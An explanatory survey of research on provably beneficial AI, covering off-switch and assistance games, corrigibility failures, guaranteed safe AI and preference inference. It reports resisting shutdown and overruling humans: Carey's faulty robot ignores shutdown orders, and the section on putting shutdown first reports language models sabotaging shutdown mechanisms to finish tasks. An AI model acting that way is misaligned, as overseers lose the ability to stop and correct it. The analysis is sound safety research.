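The off-switch theorem and the non-negative value result are each about an idealised problem, so they apply to every machine that fits the problem's description, even if nobody has built one.

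Showing that a particular system solves an assistance game requires a further proof. Exact algorithms provably solve very small assistance games, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved a weaker guarantee for their learning algorithms. There is no such proof for AssistanceZero. There is also none for chatbots, since companies do not train them to solve assistance games.

Engineers can also prove that a system meets a specification, which is a formal statement of what the system must do or avoid. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives examples from existing practice, including robots that avoid collisions, drones that stay within a safe region and software for medical devices. These guarantees cover real systems, but the specifications are narrow, and none of them refers to human welfare.

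Finally, testing can put a statistical bound on the chance of harm. If a car drives a million miles without a failure, and failures are independent, its makers can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than about three times per million miles. This works for anything people can test, including chatbots, but only while conditions match those of the test. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that once human drivers are used to self-driving cars, they may drive more aggressively around them. Attackers also look for what the testers missed. Users got around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, although OpenAI had evaluated it for months.

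Russell's claim that the machine is beneficial is a theorem about an idealised problem, so its practical value depends on how closely real machines and people match its assumptions. It assumes that the robot has the right prior and the right form of reward function, hears the human correctly and reasons flawlessly, and that asking the human has no drawbacks. The off-switch theorem also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows.

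### A wrong prior

In the desk-clearing example, the robot believes that a clear desk is worth +10 to eight people in ten and −20 to the other two. Suppose the true split is even. Acting at once is then worth

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5

although the robot still calculates 4.

This mistake does not harm a rational human, because the robot still waits for her decision. But if she presses the wrong button 40 per cent of the time, the robot clears the desk without asking. Her expected loss is then 5, so she would have been better off with no robot. With the right prior, the robot would have calculated expected values of −5 for acting and −1 for waiting, and would have switched itself off.

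Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, sees this dependence on the prior as a failure of the whole approach. The off-switch game was supposed to free designers from specifying the right reward function, but they would instead have to specify the right prior, which is presumably just as hard.

Unlike a robot with a fixed objective, which never revises it, a robot with a poor prior can learn the true objective, provided that the prior gives it some probability. The problem is serious when that probability is zero, because no evidence can then raise it.

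### A wrong model

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) worked out what happens when a programming error makes a robot rule out the true reward function. The robot chooses between a safe plan worth 1 and a risky plan worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The risky plan is therefore worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. At each step the human recommends an action, and the robot decides whether to follow the recommendation.

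In one robot out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign. This robot calculates the value of the risky plan as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54, so it prefers that plan whatever it believes about θ. When θ is 1, which happens to 5 per cent of all users, the human loses 50. Those cases reduce her expected reward by 2.5. She can never gain more than 2, so no instructions will make the robot worth having.

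Adding a shutdown button does not help with the faulty robot, because it treats her order to shut down as evidence about θ, and no value of θ would make it stop. If engineers hard-code the robot to obey the button, she can recommend the safe plan and press the button if the robot does not follow it. Her expected reward is then 0.9.

Hard-coding works only if the robot cannot avoid situations where the button is active. Carey considered two ways to remove its motive to avoid them. A large reward for shutting down makes the robot shut down even when it is working properly, so the robot achieves nothing. A reward equal to whatever the robot would have gained by carrying on leaves it almost indifferent, so a trivial advantage, such as being able to use the button's hardware for something else, can determine what it does.

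In another proposal, from Milli and colleagues, the robot obeys for a trial period while it checks how well its model predicts the human's orders. If the model predicts badly, the robot defers to her permanently. Carey's counterexample is a robot that cannot tell a good action from a bad one and gives both the same label. It predicts her orders perfectly, passes the trial and then does the bad action every time.

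Carey concludes that the theorems are no substitute for a working shutdown button. The button is for cases where everything else has failed, so it should work even if the designers got the prior, the reward function or the list of actions wrong. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify and works even if the rest of the program is full of mistakes, and thinks it is feasible to build one into an assistance game. The robot would also need a small incentive to keep the module, which the two rewards failed to provide.

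### Unreliable answers

A confident robot may act without asking a person, even one who rarely makes mistakes. Neth uses such a case to distinguish listening from obeying. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking is equally likely to have any value to her from −10 to 90, so booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Rob asks and Alice answers perfectly, she approves nine times in ten, and those bookings are worth 45 on average. Asking is therefore worth 40.5, only 0.5 more than booking at once.

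Now let her answer be misleading with probability ε, because the line is noisy or because she isn't being honest with Rob or herself. Asking is then worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

which falls below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent.

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information cannot hurt a decision-maker. Neth points out that the off-switch theorem differs because Good's decision-maker can do anything after seeing the information, whereas a robot that defers has to do what the human says. When ε is 2 per cent, deferring is worth 39.7. Hearing Alice's answer and then choosing freely is worth 40, because Rob would book the hotel even after hearing a no, so Rob loses nothing by listening to her but has no reason to obey.

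Neth accepts that a Rob with a sensible prior is right to ignore an answer that is probably a mistake. But a Rob with a strange prior will ignore her just as readily, and the decision may matter more than the choice of a hotel. Neth borrows Russell's example of a machine whose plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange.

The result also assumes that asking the human has no downside for her. In the desk example, a rational human's answer adds 4 units of value, so the robot won't ask if interrupting her would lose more than that.

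### Robots that know they are unsure

Good's result applies to a decision-maker who maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Neth doubts that real machines will do either. Exact updating is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for all large problems. A machine that gives any probability to its own updating going wrong will, in some situations, do better to refuse free information. Designers might also want a cautious machine that gives extra weight to the worst case, but such a machine may avoid asking questions because the answers could mislead it.

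Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon reply to several of these criticisms in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. They accept that machines can only approximate Bayes' rule but argue that approximating it is far better than ignoring uncertainty.

A robot that is certain how much each option is worth to a human never defers to her if she sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose it estimates that its new plan is worth 6 to her and her present arrangement is worth 4, and it treats both numbers as exact. If she picks the better option 90 per cent of the time, deferring to her is worth 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 4 = 5.8, which is less than 6, so the robot goes ahead. The same is true with different numbers, because a mixture of a better option and a worse one is always worth less than the better one alone. If the robot allows that its plan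 might be worth only 3, it could learn something from her decision, and the value of that information may exceed the loss from her mistakes.

Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned a person's utility function from 30 noisy preferences. A robot that kept only its best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. Three methods that represented uncertainty more or less accurately led to broadly similar decisions.

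This result gives designers a requirement to meet but does not restore the guarantee. Uncertainty is necessary for deference to an imperfect human but not sufficient, as the desk example shows. Benavoli and colleagues also concede that nobody has settled how a machine should keep updating its beliefs over time, or whether it would.

### What the human cannot see

In the off-switch game, the human knows exactly what the robot's action is worth to her. In practice the robot may know things that she doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, work through an example in which a woman wants an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, which works on version 1.0, or modern code, which works on 2.0.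 All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for her decision, she does best to refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2. This gives an expected payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, which gives (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Garber and colleagues show that this is the only optimal arrangement. The assistant therefore bypasses the human when the code is legacy, even though she is perfectly rational.

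The bypassing raises her expected payoff, so the example is consistent with the non-negative value result. But it shows that a beneficial assistant may not accept the off switch. When both sides have private information, a designer may have to choose between an assistant that is beneficial and one that accepts the off switch.

Garber and colleagues also prove that if the human knows everything the assistant knows, the assistant can always defer to her without loss. If the assistant knows everything she knows, it never needs to defer. When each knows something the other doesn't, there are games in which giving the human more information, or the assistant less, makes the assistant defer less often, even though these seem like obvious ways to increase deference.

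If the assistant can pass on everything it has seen, the human can safely make every decision. In the file example, it would only have to tell her which kind of code it has, and the expected payoff would rise to 2. But a limited channel can make deference rarer than it would be with no channel, which is a problem for any assistant that knows far more than it could explain. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that Garber's assumption undermines both their own guarantees and the original ones, and they leave a solution to future work.

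### When the machine has learned all it can

The robot in the off-switch game can find out what its action is worth only by asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation. If there are other sources of information, the robot may have an incentive to disable the switch, learn from them and then decide for itself.

Suppose that the desk-clearing robot can read a woman's old emails and tell from them, with a 2 per cent error rate, whether the order of her papers matters. She herself presses the wrong button 10 per cent of the time. Asking her is worth 6.8. Reading the emails and then deciding is worth

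0.8 × 0.98 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.02 × 20 = 7.76

and once the robot has read them, it has no reason to ask her at all, whatever it found.

Critics call the general problem "fully updated deference". A robot that is uncertain about what the human wants will defer only as long as the human can tell it something it doesn't know. Once it has absorbed all the evidence it can get, the human can't resolve any uncertainty that remains. The robot will then act on its best estimate, and an order to stop will not change that estimate.

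Defenders answer that this is how a good assistant should behave. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records the disagreement, with Milli and colleagues regarding the robot's behaviour as a feature and Carey regarding it as a bug. *Human Control* (2023), by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, sets out conditions under which the defenders are right. It proves that a robot in an assistance game will shut down whenever a vigilant human would ask it to, provided that four things are true:

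- The robot can work out her values from what it observes.
- It controls whether it shuts down.
- She never asks for a shutdown that would make things worse.
- It knows everything she has observed.

Such a robot doesn't need to defer, because it would stop on its own, but the proof assumes that it has learned the right values. The robot with the plus sign has also learned all it can, and it overrules the human just as confidently. Neither robot can tell which of the two it is, so the objection holds in exactly the cases for which people want an off switch.

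### Putting shutdown first

If uncertainty cannot guarantee a working off switch, designers could give shutdown instructions their own priority. Benavoli and colleagues cite an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models were warned that they would be shut down partway through a series of tasks. Several, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism so they could finish.

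The simplest remedy is a bonus for obeying a shutdown order. If obeying is worth 100 and each completed task is worth 10, a robot with three tasks left will shut down, but one with eleven left will not. A larger bonus only raises the number of tasks needed to outweigh it. An infinite bonus fails in a different way, because infinity plus 10 equals infinity plus 20, so the robot can no longer rank better work above worse.

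Benavoli and colleagues therefore put utilities on two levels. The robot compares its options on compliance first, and considers the tasks only if the options tie. Mathematicians call such a scale non-Archimedean, because no number of tasks is worth as much as one act of compliance.

The top level also has to depend on what the human has asked for. A robot that always prefers being off will press its own shutdown button, and one that always prefers being on will stop the human from pressing it. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot can avoid both faults only if its preference changes with her instruction. They doubt that a robot would reliably learn this from examples. If the training data don't record whether she had asked for a shutdown, the robot will learn to prefer whichever outcome was more common.

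Strict priority works better for shutdown than for most rules. If "do not kill" were on the top level, a robot would refuse to drive anywhere, since every car journey carries some risk of killing someone. An instruction to shut down is clearer, and people can prepare for the consequences, as airlines do by having a pilot on board in case the autopilot shuts off. But the same problem could return if some of the robot's options made compliance slightly more likely than others. The robot would then choose by the top level alone and never get around to its tasks.

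Benavoli and colleagues have proved that a utility function of this shape meets the requirements. They leave open how to give a real system such a function.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Neth describes a general dilemma in which strong assumptions let one prove interesting things about machines that may never exist, while proofs from weak assumptions would cover real machines but establish little. Neth allows that some set of assumptions might avoid both problems, but sees no particular reason to expect it.

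Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Russell, advocate a family of approaches that they call guaranteed safe AI. These aim to prove safety, and they can treat the AI system itself as a black box, so they need no assumptions about how it reasons. Each has three components:

- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world;
- a **safety specification**, which defines the effects that people would accept;
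- a **verifier**, which checks the system against the specification within the world model and produces a guarantee that others can inspect.

The guarantee can be a proof that the system never breaks the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it does. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, where ad hoc testing is level 1 and a proof short enough for people to read is level 10. They consider the guarantees strong only at the top three levels. They also rank specifications, from none up to one that "completely encodes all things that humans might want, in all contexts".

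In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed building provably compliant systems from the hardware up, starting with sensors and chips that provably reveal tampering, because attackers have broken into formally verified software through the hardware it runs on. They suggest first applying this to products with simple specifications, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens and AI chips that work only in certain places or for a limited time.

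#### Safe is not the same as beneficial

A system either meets a safety specification or doesn't, whereas its benefit is measured against a baseline. Suppose the desk-clearing robot may disturb important papers for at most 1 per cent of people. A robot that acts at once fails because it disturbs such papers for 20 per cent of people, even though its expected value is positive. A robot that asks first passes, at 0.8 per cent, if people make mistakes 4 per cent of the time when they answer, and a robot that never moves also passes.

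Dalrymple and colleagues insist that a system should be able to satisfy its specification completely. Once it has, it has no reason to optimise further, whereas a machine that maximises the satisfaction of human preferences has no such stopping point. This difference matters because the pressure to keep optimising is what makes a badly chosen objective dangerous.

"Provably beneficial" has been mentioned as one specification that a verifier could check for a system in an assistance game. This check would need a world model that includes how people's behaviour relates to their preferences, which is much harder to model than the range of a robot's arm.

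A safety proof can avoid predicting people precisely. The world model can list everything a person might do, and the verifier can check that the system is safe in every case. Trying to prove benefit this way tends to be uninformative, because only a robot that does nothing is certain to harm nobody, whoever the human is and whatever she does. In the desk example, if the human might press the wrong button every time, waiting for her is worth 8 − 12 = −4, and acting at once is worth −20 to the people whose papers matter.

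#### Where the work stands

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss examples ranging from applications that are feasible now or soon, such as translating software between programming languages with a proof that it still does the same thing, to household robots and medical advisers. They say the more ambitious ones do not exist yet.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked when the paper came out, supports this research through its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams working on formal verification, category theory (a branch of abstract mathematics) and how to fit the technology into society. It lists funding for the programme as open. Proving that a general-purpose assistant is safe in the open world remains one of the field's goals.

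### Can anyone model the world well enough?

A proof about a world model protects people only if the world behaves like the model. Critics of guaranteed safe AI object that the world is too complex and chaotic for any model to match it that closely. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies.

One proposal is to include uncertainty in the model, so that a more doubtful model produces a weaker guarantee. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, then a system that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This guarantee can weaken quickly. With an error rate of one in a thousand, it falls to 90 per cent after 100 steps and 37 per cent after 1,000. Calculating this bound also requires knowing ε.

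They argue next that an AI system could seriously threaten humanity only if it could make complicated plans that reliably work, which would require the world to be predictable enough to model. This reply is weaker than it looks, because a safety proof has to cover every route to disaster, while an attacker needs to understand only one.

Their third reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least lets people examine those beliefs. That is a good reason to prefer this approach to untested intuition, but it doesn't show that anyone can build a good enough model. The word "guaranteed" may also lead people to forget the assumptions that the model was meant to expose.

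The philosopher Marcus Arvan goes further and argues that nobody can ever establish that a large language model is aligned. Researchers have to judge what a model has learned largely from its past behavior. However much they observe, the evidence will fit an aligned model no better than it fits endlessly many models that behave well until some future condition arises and then misbehave. Since there are far more misaligned possibilities than aligned ones, Arvan concludes that misalignment is always much more probable.

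The first half of this argument is a fair warning about testing, and Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar point about systems that might recognise a test and behave differently during it. The conclusion about probability doesn't follow, because we can't infer how likely each possibility is from how many there are. For example, there are endlessly many theories on which a bridge stands until next Tuesday and then falls down. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. Engineers found a theory that worked well enough to rely on without ruling out every rival.

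Arvan's argument is weaker against formal proof, which can cover inputs nobody has tried. But people have to learn from limited evidence what the world is like and what they want, so the argument still partly applies to a proof of benefit.

### When proofs become cheap

Formal verification has always been expensive because it takes specialists a long time. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to take over much of this work, and AI systems have since produced computer-checked proofs of theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. People can rely on such a proof without understanding it or trusting the AI that found it, as long as they trust the program that checks it, which can be a few hundred lines long.

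This should help most where the specification is already clear, as in translating software or securing a login. It should also make theorems about assistance games more reliable. For example, a proof checker would have caught the wrong subscript in Wängberg and colleagues' published theorem.

A checker would confirm that Carey's robot maximises its reward function perfectly, but it would not catch the mistaken plus sign in the function itself. AI can help to some extent, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to propose specifications, criticise them and find cases where two candidates would give different results. But if one candidate lets the robot clear the desk and the other doesn't, somebody still has to decide which is better for the person who sits there.

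## Inferring preferences from behaviour

In an assistance game, the person at the desk decides what is better for her, and the robot has to infer this from her behaviour. Step B of the argument holds only if the robot infers the preferences she actually has.

### From choices back to preferences

Inverse reinforcement learning, the reverse of planning, infers a person's goal from their actions. Copying the actions would be simpler, but a robot that has only learned a woman's route to the coffee machine won't find it once somebody moves it. Designers also need to know the goal if the robot is to do the job better than she does, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

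A person's actions are usually consistent with many different goals. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling all her utilities would not change how she ranks her options. More observation removes some of the rest. If she always takes the stairs, she may like exercise or hate waiting for the lift, and watching her in a building where the lift is always waiting would show which. But this reasoning assumes that she picks the best action available, which people often fail to do.

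The usual way to allow for mistakes is to treat the person as a noisy chooser, who tends to pick better options but sometimes picks worse ones. The technical name is Boltzmann rationality, after a distribution in physics. The probability of a choice is proportional to the exponential of its expected utility:

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × EU(choice))

The parameter β measures how reliable the person is. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to picking the best option every time. With two options, only the difference between them matters:

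P(coffee) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [U(coffee) − U(tea)]))

Of the two women in the drinks example, the coffee drinker values coffee at 1 and tea at 0.6, while the tea drinker values tea at 1 and coffee at 0.2. The robot starts with a 70 per cent probability that it is serving the coffee drinker, and then it sees the woman it is serving take tea.

| | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a coffee drinker takes tea | 40% | 2% |
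| Chance that a tea drinker takes tea | 69% | over 99.9% |
| Robot's new belief that she is a coffee drinker | 58% | 4% |

With the lower β, the robot still infers that she probably prefers coffee, while with the higher β it infers that she almost certainly doesn't. She did the same thing in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the assumption about how often she makes mistakes.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the most common model of imperfect choice in AI alignment. Researchers also apply it to the ratings that companies use to train chatbots, where the choice is a rater's judgment that one answer is better than another.

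The model handles random mistakes well but regular ones badly. Suppose the woman prefers coffee, but the tea is at the front of the cupboard and she is half asleep, so she takes tea seven mornings in ten. With β = 1, the robot's belief that she is a tea drinker rises from 30 to 73 per cent after ten such mornings, and to near certainty after a hundred. The model assumes that she picks her favourite more often than anything else, so the robot treats a regular mistake as a preference, and more data makes it more confident in the wrong answer.

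### Blunders at chess

Russell illustrates the problem with a chess player who makes a losing move. The move does not show that the player wanted to lose.

Sometimes, though, a player wants to lose. *Large language models can provide "normative assumptions" for learning human preferences* compares Garry Kasparov, playing a computer with $700,000 at stake, with a parent playing a young daughter. If Kasparov plays badly, he has made a mistake, but the parent may play badly on purpose to give the child confidence, and may still fail to lose because she doesn't see the trick that would win her the game. An observer can't distinguish these cases by the moves alone and has to know who is playing and why. As the title suggests, a language model might supply that knowledge.

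### The same behaviour, opposite wishes

Armstrong and Mindermann worked out what a machine could infer without such knowledge. They made its task as easy as possible by assuming that it is given what the person would do in every situation. They modelled the person as a reward function, R, which is what she wants, and a planner, p, which is the procedure, including any biases, that turns her wants into actions. The machine has to infer both R and p from her behaviour alone.

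Their first theorem takes one line to prove. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because there is always some planner that ignores the reward function and produces that behaviour anyway. If a woman always takes coffee, for example, all of these accounts fit:

- She likes coffee best and always picks what she likes best.
- She likes coffee least and always picks what she likes least.
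- She has no preferences and takes coffee mechanically.

A robot that accepts the first account will bring her coffee, and one that accepts the second will bring her a different drink. Asking her doesn't help, because her answer is also behaviour, and someone who always acts against her own wishes would ask for the drink she likes least.

Scientists usually choose between rival explanations by preferring the simpler one, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this rule fails for inferring preferences from behaviour. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. A program might describe a person as having sensible wants and a human-like planner. A programmer can make it describe someone who has the opposite wants and always acts against them by reversing the sign of the wants and having the planner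 reverse it back. This adds only a few characters, so the two accounts are about equally simple.

The account in which she acts mechanically is among the simplest. Any complete account has to generate her behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour, and the mechanical account is barely longer than that description.

These results depend on the programming language, because someone could invent one in which the sensible account is the shortest program. They hold for any language that can briefly express operations such as reversing a sign. The claim that the sensible account is more complex than the mechanical one is only a conjecture, though the detail in real biases supports it. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. An accurate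 account of a person would have to include such effects. The result about opposite wishes does not depend on the conjecture.

In physics, this kind of ambiguity would be harmless because, as *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* observes, two theories that make the same predictions are equally good for that purpose. But a robot has to act on what it infers. If it gave equal probability to a reward function and its opposite, every action would have an expected value of ½R − ½R = 0, and the robot would have no reason to choose one action over another.

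Benavoli and colleagues criticise an earlier analysis of the off-switch game for unrealistically modelling an irrational human as someone who reliably seeks out what they like least. They are surely right, but they know this from their understanding of people, and a machine could not learn it from observed choices alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call such background beliefs normative assumptions. People must share many of them, since they often agree about each other's wishes and mistakes.

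So a proof that a machine serves someone's real preferences needs a premise about human psychology that observing their behaviour cannot provide. A good enough premise may exist, and Armstrong and Mindermann say their result is "no reason for despair".

### Assumptions that break the tie

Designers could build known psychological biases, such as overvaluing immediate rewards, into the model. The robot would then misread only behaviour caused by other biases, but nobody knows how many of those there are.

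Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer the general principle of resource rationality, on which people make sensible use of limited time, attention and memory. Habits, for example, save the effort of planning. A robot that assumed this could explain the woman's choice of tea by where the jar stands and how tired she is, and it would give more weight to what she chose after thinking it over. The principle also counts against the perverse account, because finding the worst option every time takes as much thought as finding the best, and a person who used her mind sensibly would not spend effort that way.

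Armstrong and Mindermann considered related ideas and found them extremely difficult to put into practice. They also doubted the version that explains people's biases by the environments humans evolved in, because it assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

Another proposal, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues credit to Shah and others in 2019, is to learn a person's biases from data along with her preferences. The theorem applies to this proposal too, unless something restricts the biases that the machine considers. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a promising attempt in which the machine starts by assuming a noisy chooser and then adjusts the model to fit someone who errs systematically. The starting point serves as a normative assumption because it is much closer to the sensible account than to the perverse one.

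### What uncertain decisions reveal

Some choices are also more informative than others. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies people who must make yes-or-no decisions without knowing the right answer. An emergency doctor, for example, has to decide whether to treat a patient who may be having a heart attack. She could treat someone who is well or fail to treat someone who is ill. Let c be the weight she gives to the first mistake and 1 − c the weight she gives to the second. If q is the probability that the patient is having a heart attack, her best rule is to treat whenever q is at least c.

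An observer who knows q for each patient can therefore find c by looking for the value of q at which the doctor starts treating. If she starts at 10 per cent, then c is 0.1, and she regards a missed heart attack as nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. The observer learns nothing about this trade-off from an obvious case, because every doctor treats a patient who is certainly having a heart attack.

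The number of decisions needed to find c to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, is

m = ln(2/δ) / (p × ε)

where p measures how densely the cases cluster around her threshold. If the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then p is 1, and 185 decisions are enough to locate the threshold to within two percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. If close cases are a tenth as common, it takes ten times as many. If every case is clear, no number is enough.

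An observer can still infer people's preferences when they make some kinds of mistakes. A doctor in a hurry may look only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows this, her decision threshold is about as easy to infer as it would be if she made no mistakes. An observer who doesn't know what she is ignoring can sometimes still infer the threshold, but needs to see more decisions. If the observer knows only that her decisions are close to the best possible, no amount of data will be enough to determine her preferences.

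Laidlaw and Russell still need assumptions. They assume that the doctor always prefers a correct decision to a mistake, which rules out the perverse account. They also assume that she and the observer agree about the probabilities. Suppose she takes a 10 per cent risk to be 20 per cent. The observer will conclude that she regards a miss as nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, when she regards it as only four times as bad. Finally, they assume that she maximises expected utility, though they acknowledge that real people may not.

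### Options she cannot rank

Someone can also look erratic without making any mistake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a person who must choose between staying in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say that either is better, yet not find them equally good. If she did find them equally good, a small bonus for moving would decide the matter, but it probably wouldn't. Philosophers call such options incomparable.

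Benavoli and colleagues modelled how a person chooses when a machine requires an answer. They assume that she judges her options by two separate utilities, here freedom and security, and combines them with a weight that shifts a little from one choice to the next. Suppose that staying is 8 points better for freedom and 7 points worse for security, and that she weights the two about equally. Staying is then half a point better on average, but small shifts in the weight can reverse the result. If the weight typically varies by 0.1, she will choose to stay about 63 per cent of the time.

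An option that is half a point better for both freedom and security has the same average lead, but she will choose it every time because the weighting makes no difference. Under a model that assumes a single utility function, she looks reliable about the second choice and careless about the first. Benavoli and colleagues prove that this apparent noise grows with the conflict between her two values.

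A robot that treats its estimate of a person's preferences as exact never defers to her if she seems to make mistakes. It will therefore overrule her on the decisions where her values conflict, even if she is perfectly rational.

As a remedy, Benavoli and colleagues propose letting her answer that she cannot compare the options. The machine then learns several utilities for her instead of one and prefers an option only if it scores higher on all of them. With this change, they recover the earlier result that a robot never does better by bypassing a rational human. But several utilities are harder to learn than one, so they expect such a robot to be less certain and to consult her more often. They also point out that companies usually collect ratings for chatbots by making people choose between two answers, so the training data doesn't record when people couldn't compare them.

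### What utility functions leave out

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more generally to describing people with utility functions. They criticise what they call preferentism, the view that preferences are the basic measure of value. Whether getting what they prefer makes people's lives go well is a separate question.

One criticism of the standard assistance game is that its reward function scores each moment and adds up the scores. If a woman promised her neighbour soup last week, making it today is good partly because of that promise, but the total won't reflect this unless the description of the present state includes the promise.

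A utility function over whole histories could take the promise into account, but it can fit almost any behaviour. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, this naturally suggests that they like apples more. A function that assigns 1 to that sequence of purchases and 0 to every other sequence fits equally well, but it doesn't help in deciding what to buy next.

Neither kind of function can represent incomparable options, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Russell's thought experiment about watching films of two possible lives avoids the problem with promises, since each film shows a whole life, but it still gives the viewer no way to say that she can't compare the two lives.

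Preferences also leave out reasons. A woman who chooses soup over a sandwich may be thinking of her health or of the neighbour who is coming to lunch, and a robot planning tomorrow's meal has to know which. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by separate standards, such as health and helpfulness. She then weighs the standards against each other as far as she can, which may leave some options unranked. Finally, she acts on the resulting partial ranking. The standards can be complicated. Judging whether an action was helpful, for example, requires working out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action made it easier.

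They concede that utility functions are usefully compact. A complete list of someone's comparisons between possible futures would be impossibly long, and it would give no guidance in a situation that was not on the list. They conclude that utility functions are at best approximations. This is a moderate claim, but the theorems about assistance games treat the reward function as exact.

### How 94 papers treat values

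To see how common these assumptions are, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They began with 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite four influential papers on learning from human preferences and training language assistants. They ranked the 576 by citation count and discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing. Two team members read each remaining paper and answered 13 questions about it, such as whether it defines values and whether it treats them as fixed.

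| Finding | Share of papers | Agreement between readers on the question |
|---|---|---|
| Does not define or describe values | 79% | 75% |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 89% |
| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 86% |
| Uses utility maximisation, openly or implicitly | 87% | 84% |
| Does not say whose values it means | 91% | 80% |
| Describes values without their social context | 66% | 53% |
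| Treats values as unchanging | 53% | 51% |

The last two rows deserve little weight, because the readers agreed on those questions barely more often than chance. Smart and colleagues report overall agreement of around 85 per cent, but their figures for the individual questions average about 70 per cent. The findings on preferences and utility are more reliable.

The sample also favours those findings, because papers that cite a method for learning from preferences are likely to use it, and Smart and colleagues acknowledge that maximising utility is built into the way companies train models on human ratings. So the study is good evidence about mainstream practice up to 2024 but weaker evidence about the field as a whole. The most worrying findings may be that only 29 of the 94 papers said how many people had supplied the ratings, and that those that did usually had fewer than 100.

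### Thick models of value

Philosophers call concepts such as honesty and health "thick" because they describe as well as evaluate, unlike a thin concept such as "better", which only evaluates. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI systems need thick models of value, which record what a person cares about and why.

Edelman and colleagues object mainly that revealed preferences, which are inferred from what people choose, mix values with everything else that affects behaviour. Someone who scrolls through social media for hours may be looking for company or may be unable to stop. Someone who puts career before family may be ambitious or may be giving in to pressure. Economists have tried to correct for this by excluding choices made under the influence of addiction, or by asking what people would choose with full information. Edelman and colleagues reply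 that these corrections also need normative assumptions, because the preferences themselves cannot settle which influences to exclude or what counts as full information.

Writing values down in plain language has the opposite weakness, because the words can leave open what to do in a particular case. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an assistant told to "be helpful" could follow that instruction by supplying them, refusing, or explaining the underlying ideas.

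A thick model limits what can count as a value without deciding which values are right. It might admit only things that are part of living well, and leave out things people want merely as a means, such as wealth. It might require that a community practises a norm, that a value holds up from many points of view, or that a new value corrects a fault in an old one. Edelman and colleagues also count *Beneficent Intelligence*, which emphasises real freedoms, as work of this kind.

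The best-developed example is moral graph elicitation, a method by Klingefjord and others. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would focus on when choosing their words, and records answers such as whether a reply is kind or supportive. People who disagree about abortion may agree on these considerations, whereas they would divide over which choice to recommend, and many would offer a slogan if asked for a principle.

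Edelman and colleagues describe work on thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. The approach also requires somebody to decide in advance what may count as a value. If that rule excludes whatever people usually want as a means to something else, the interviewer will keep asking a woman who wants wealth for its own sake what the money is for.

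## Is getting what you prefer the same as faring well?

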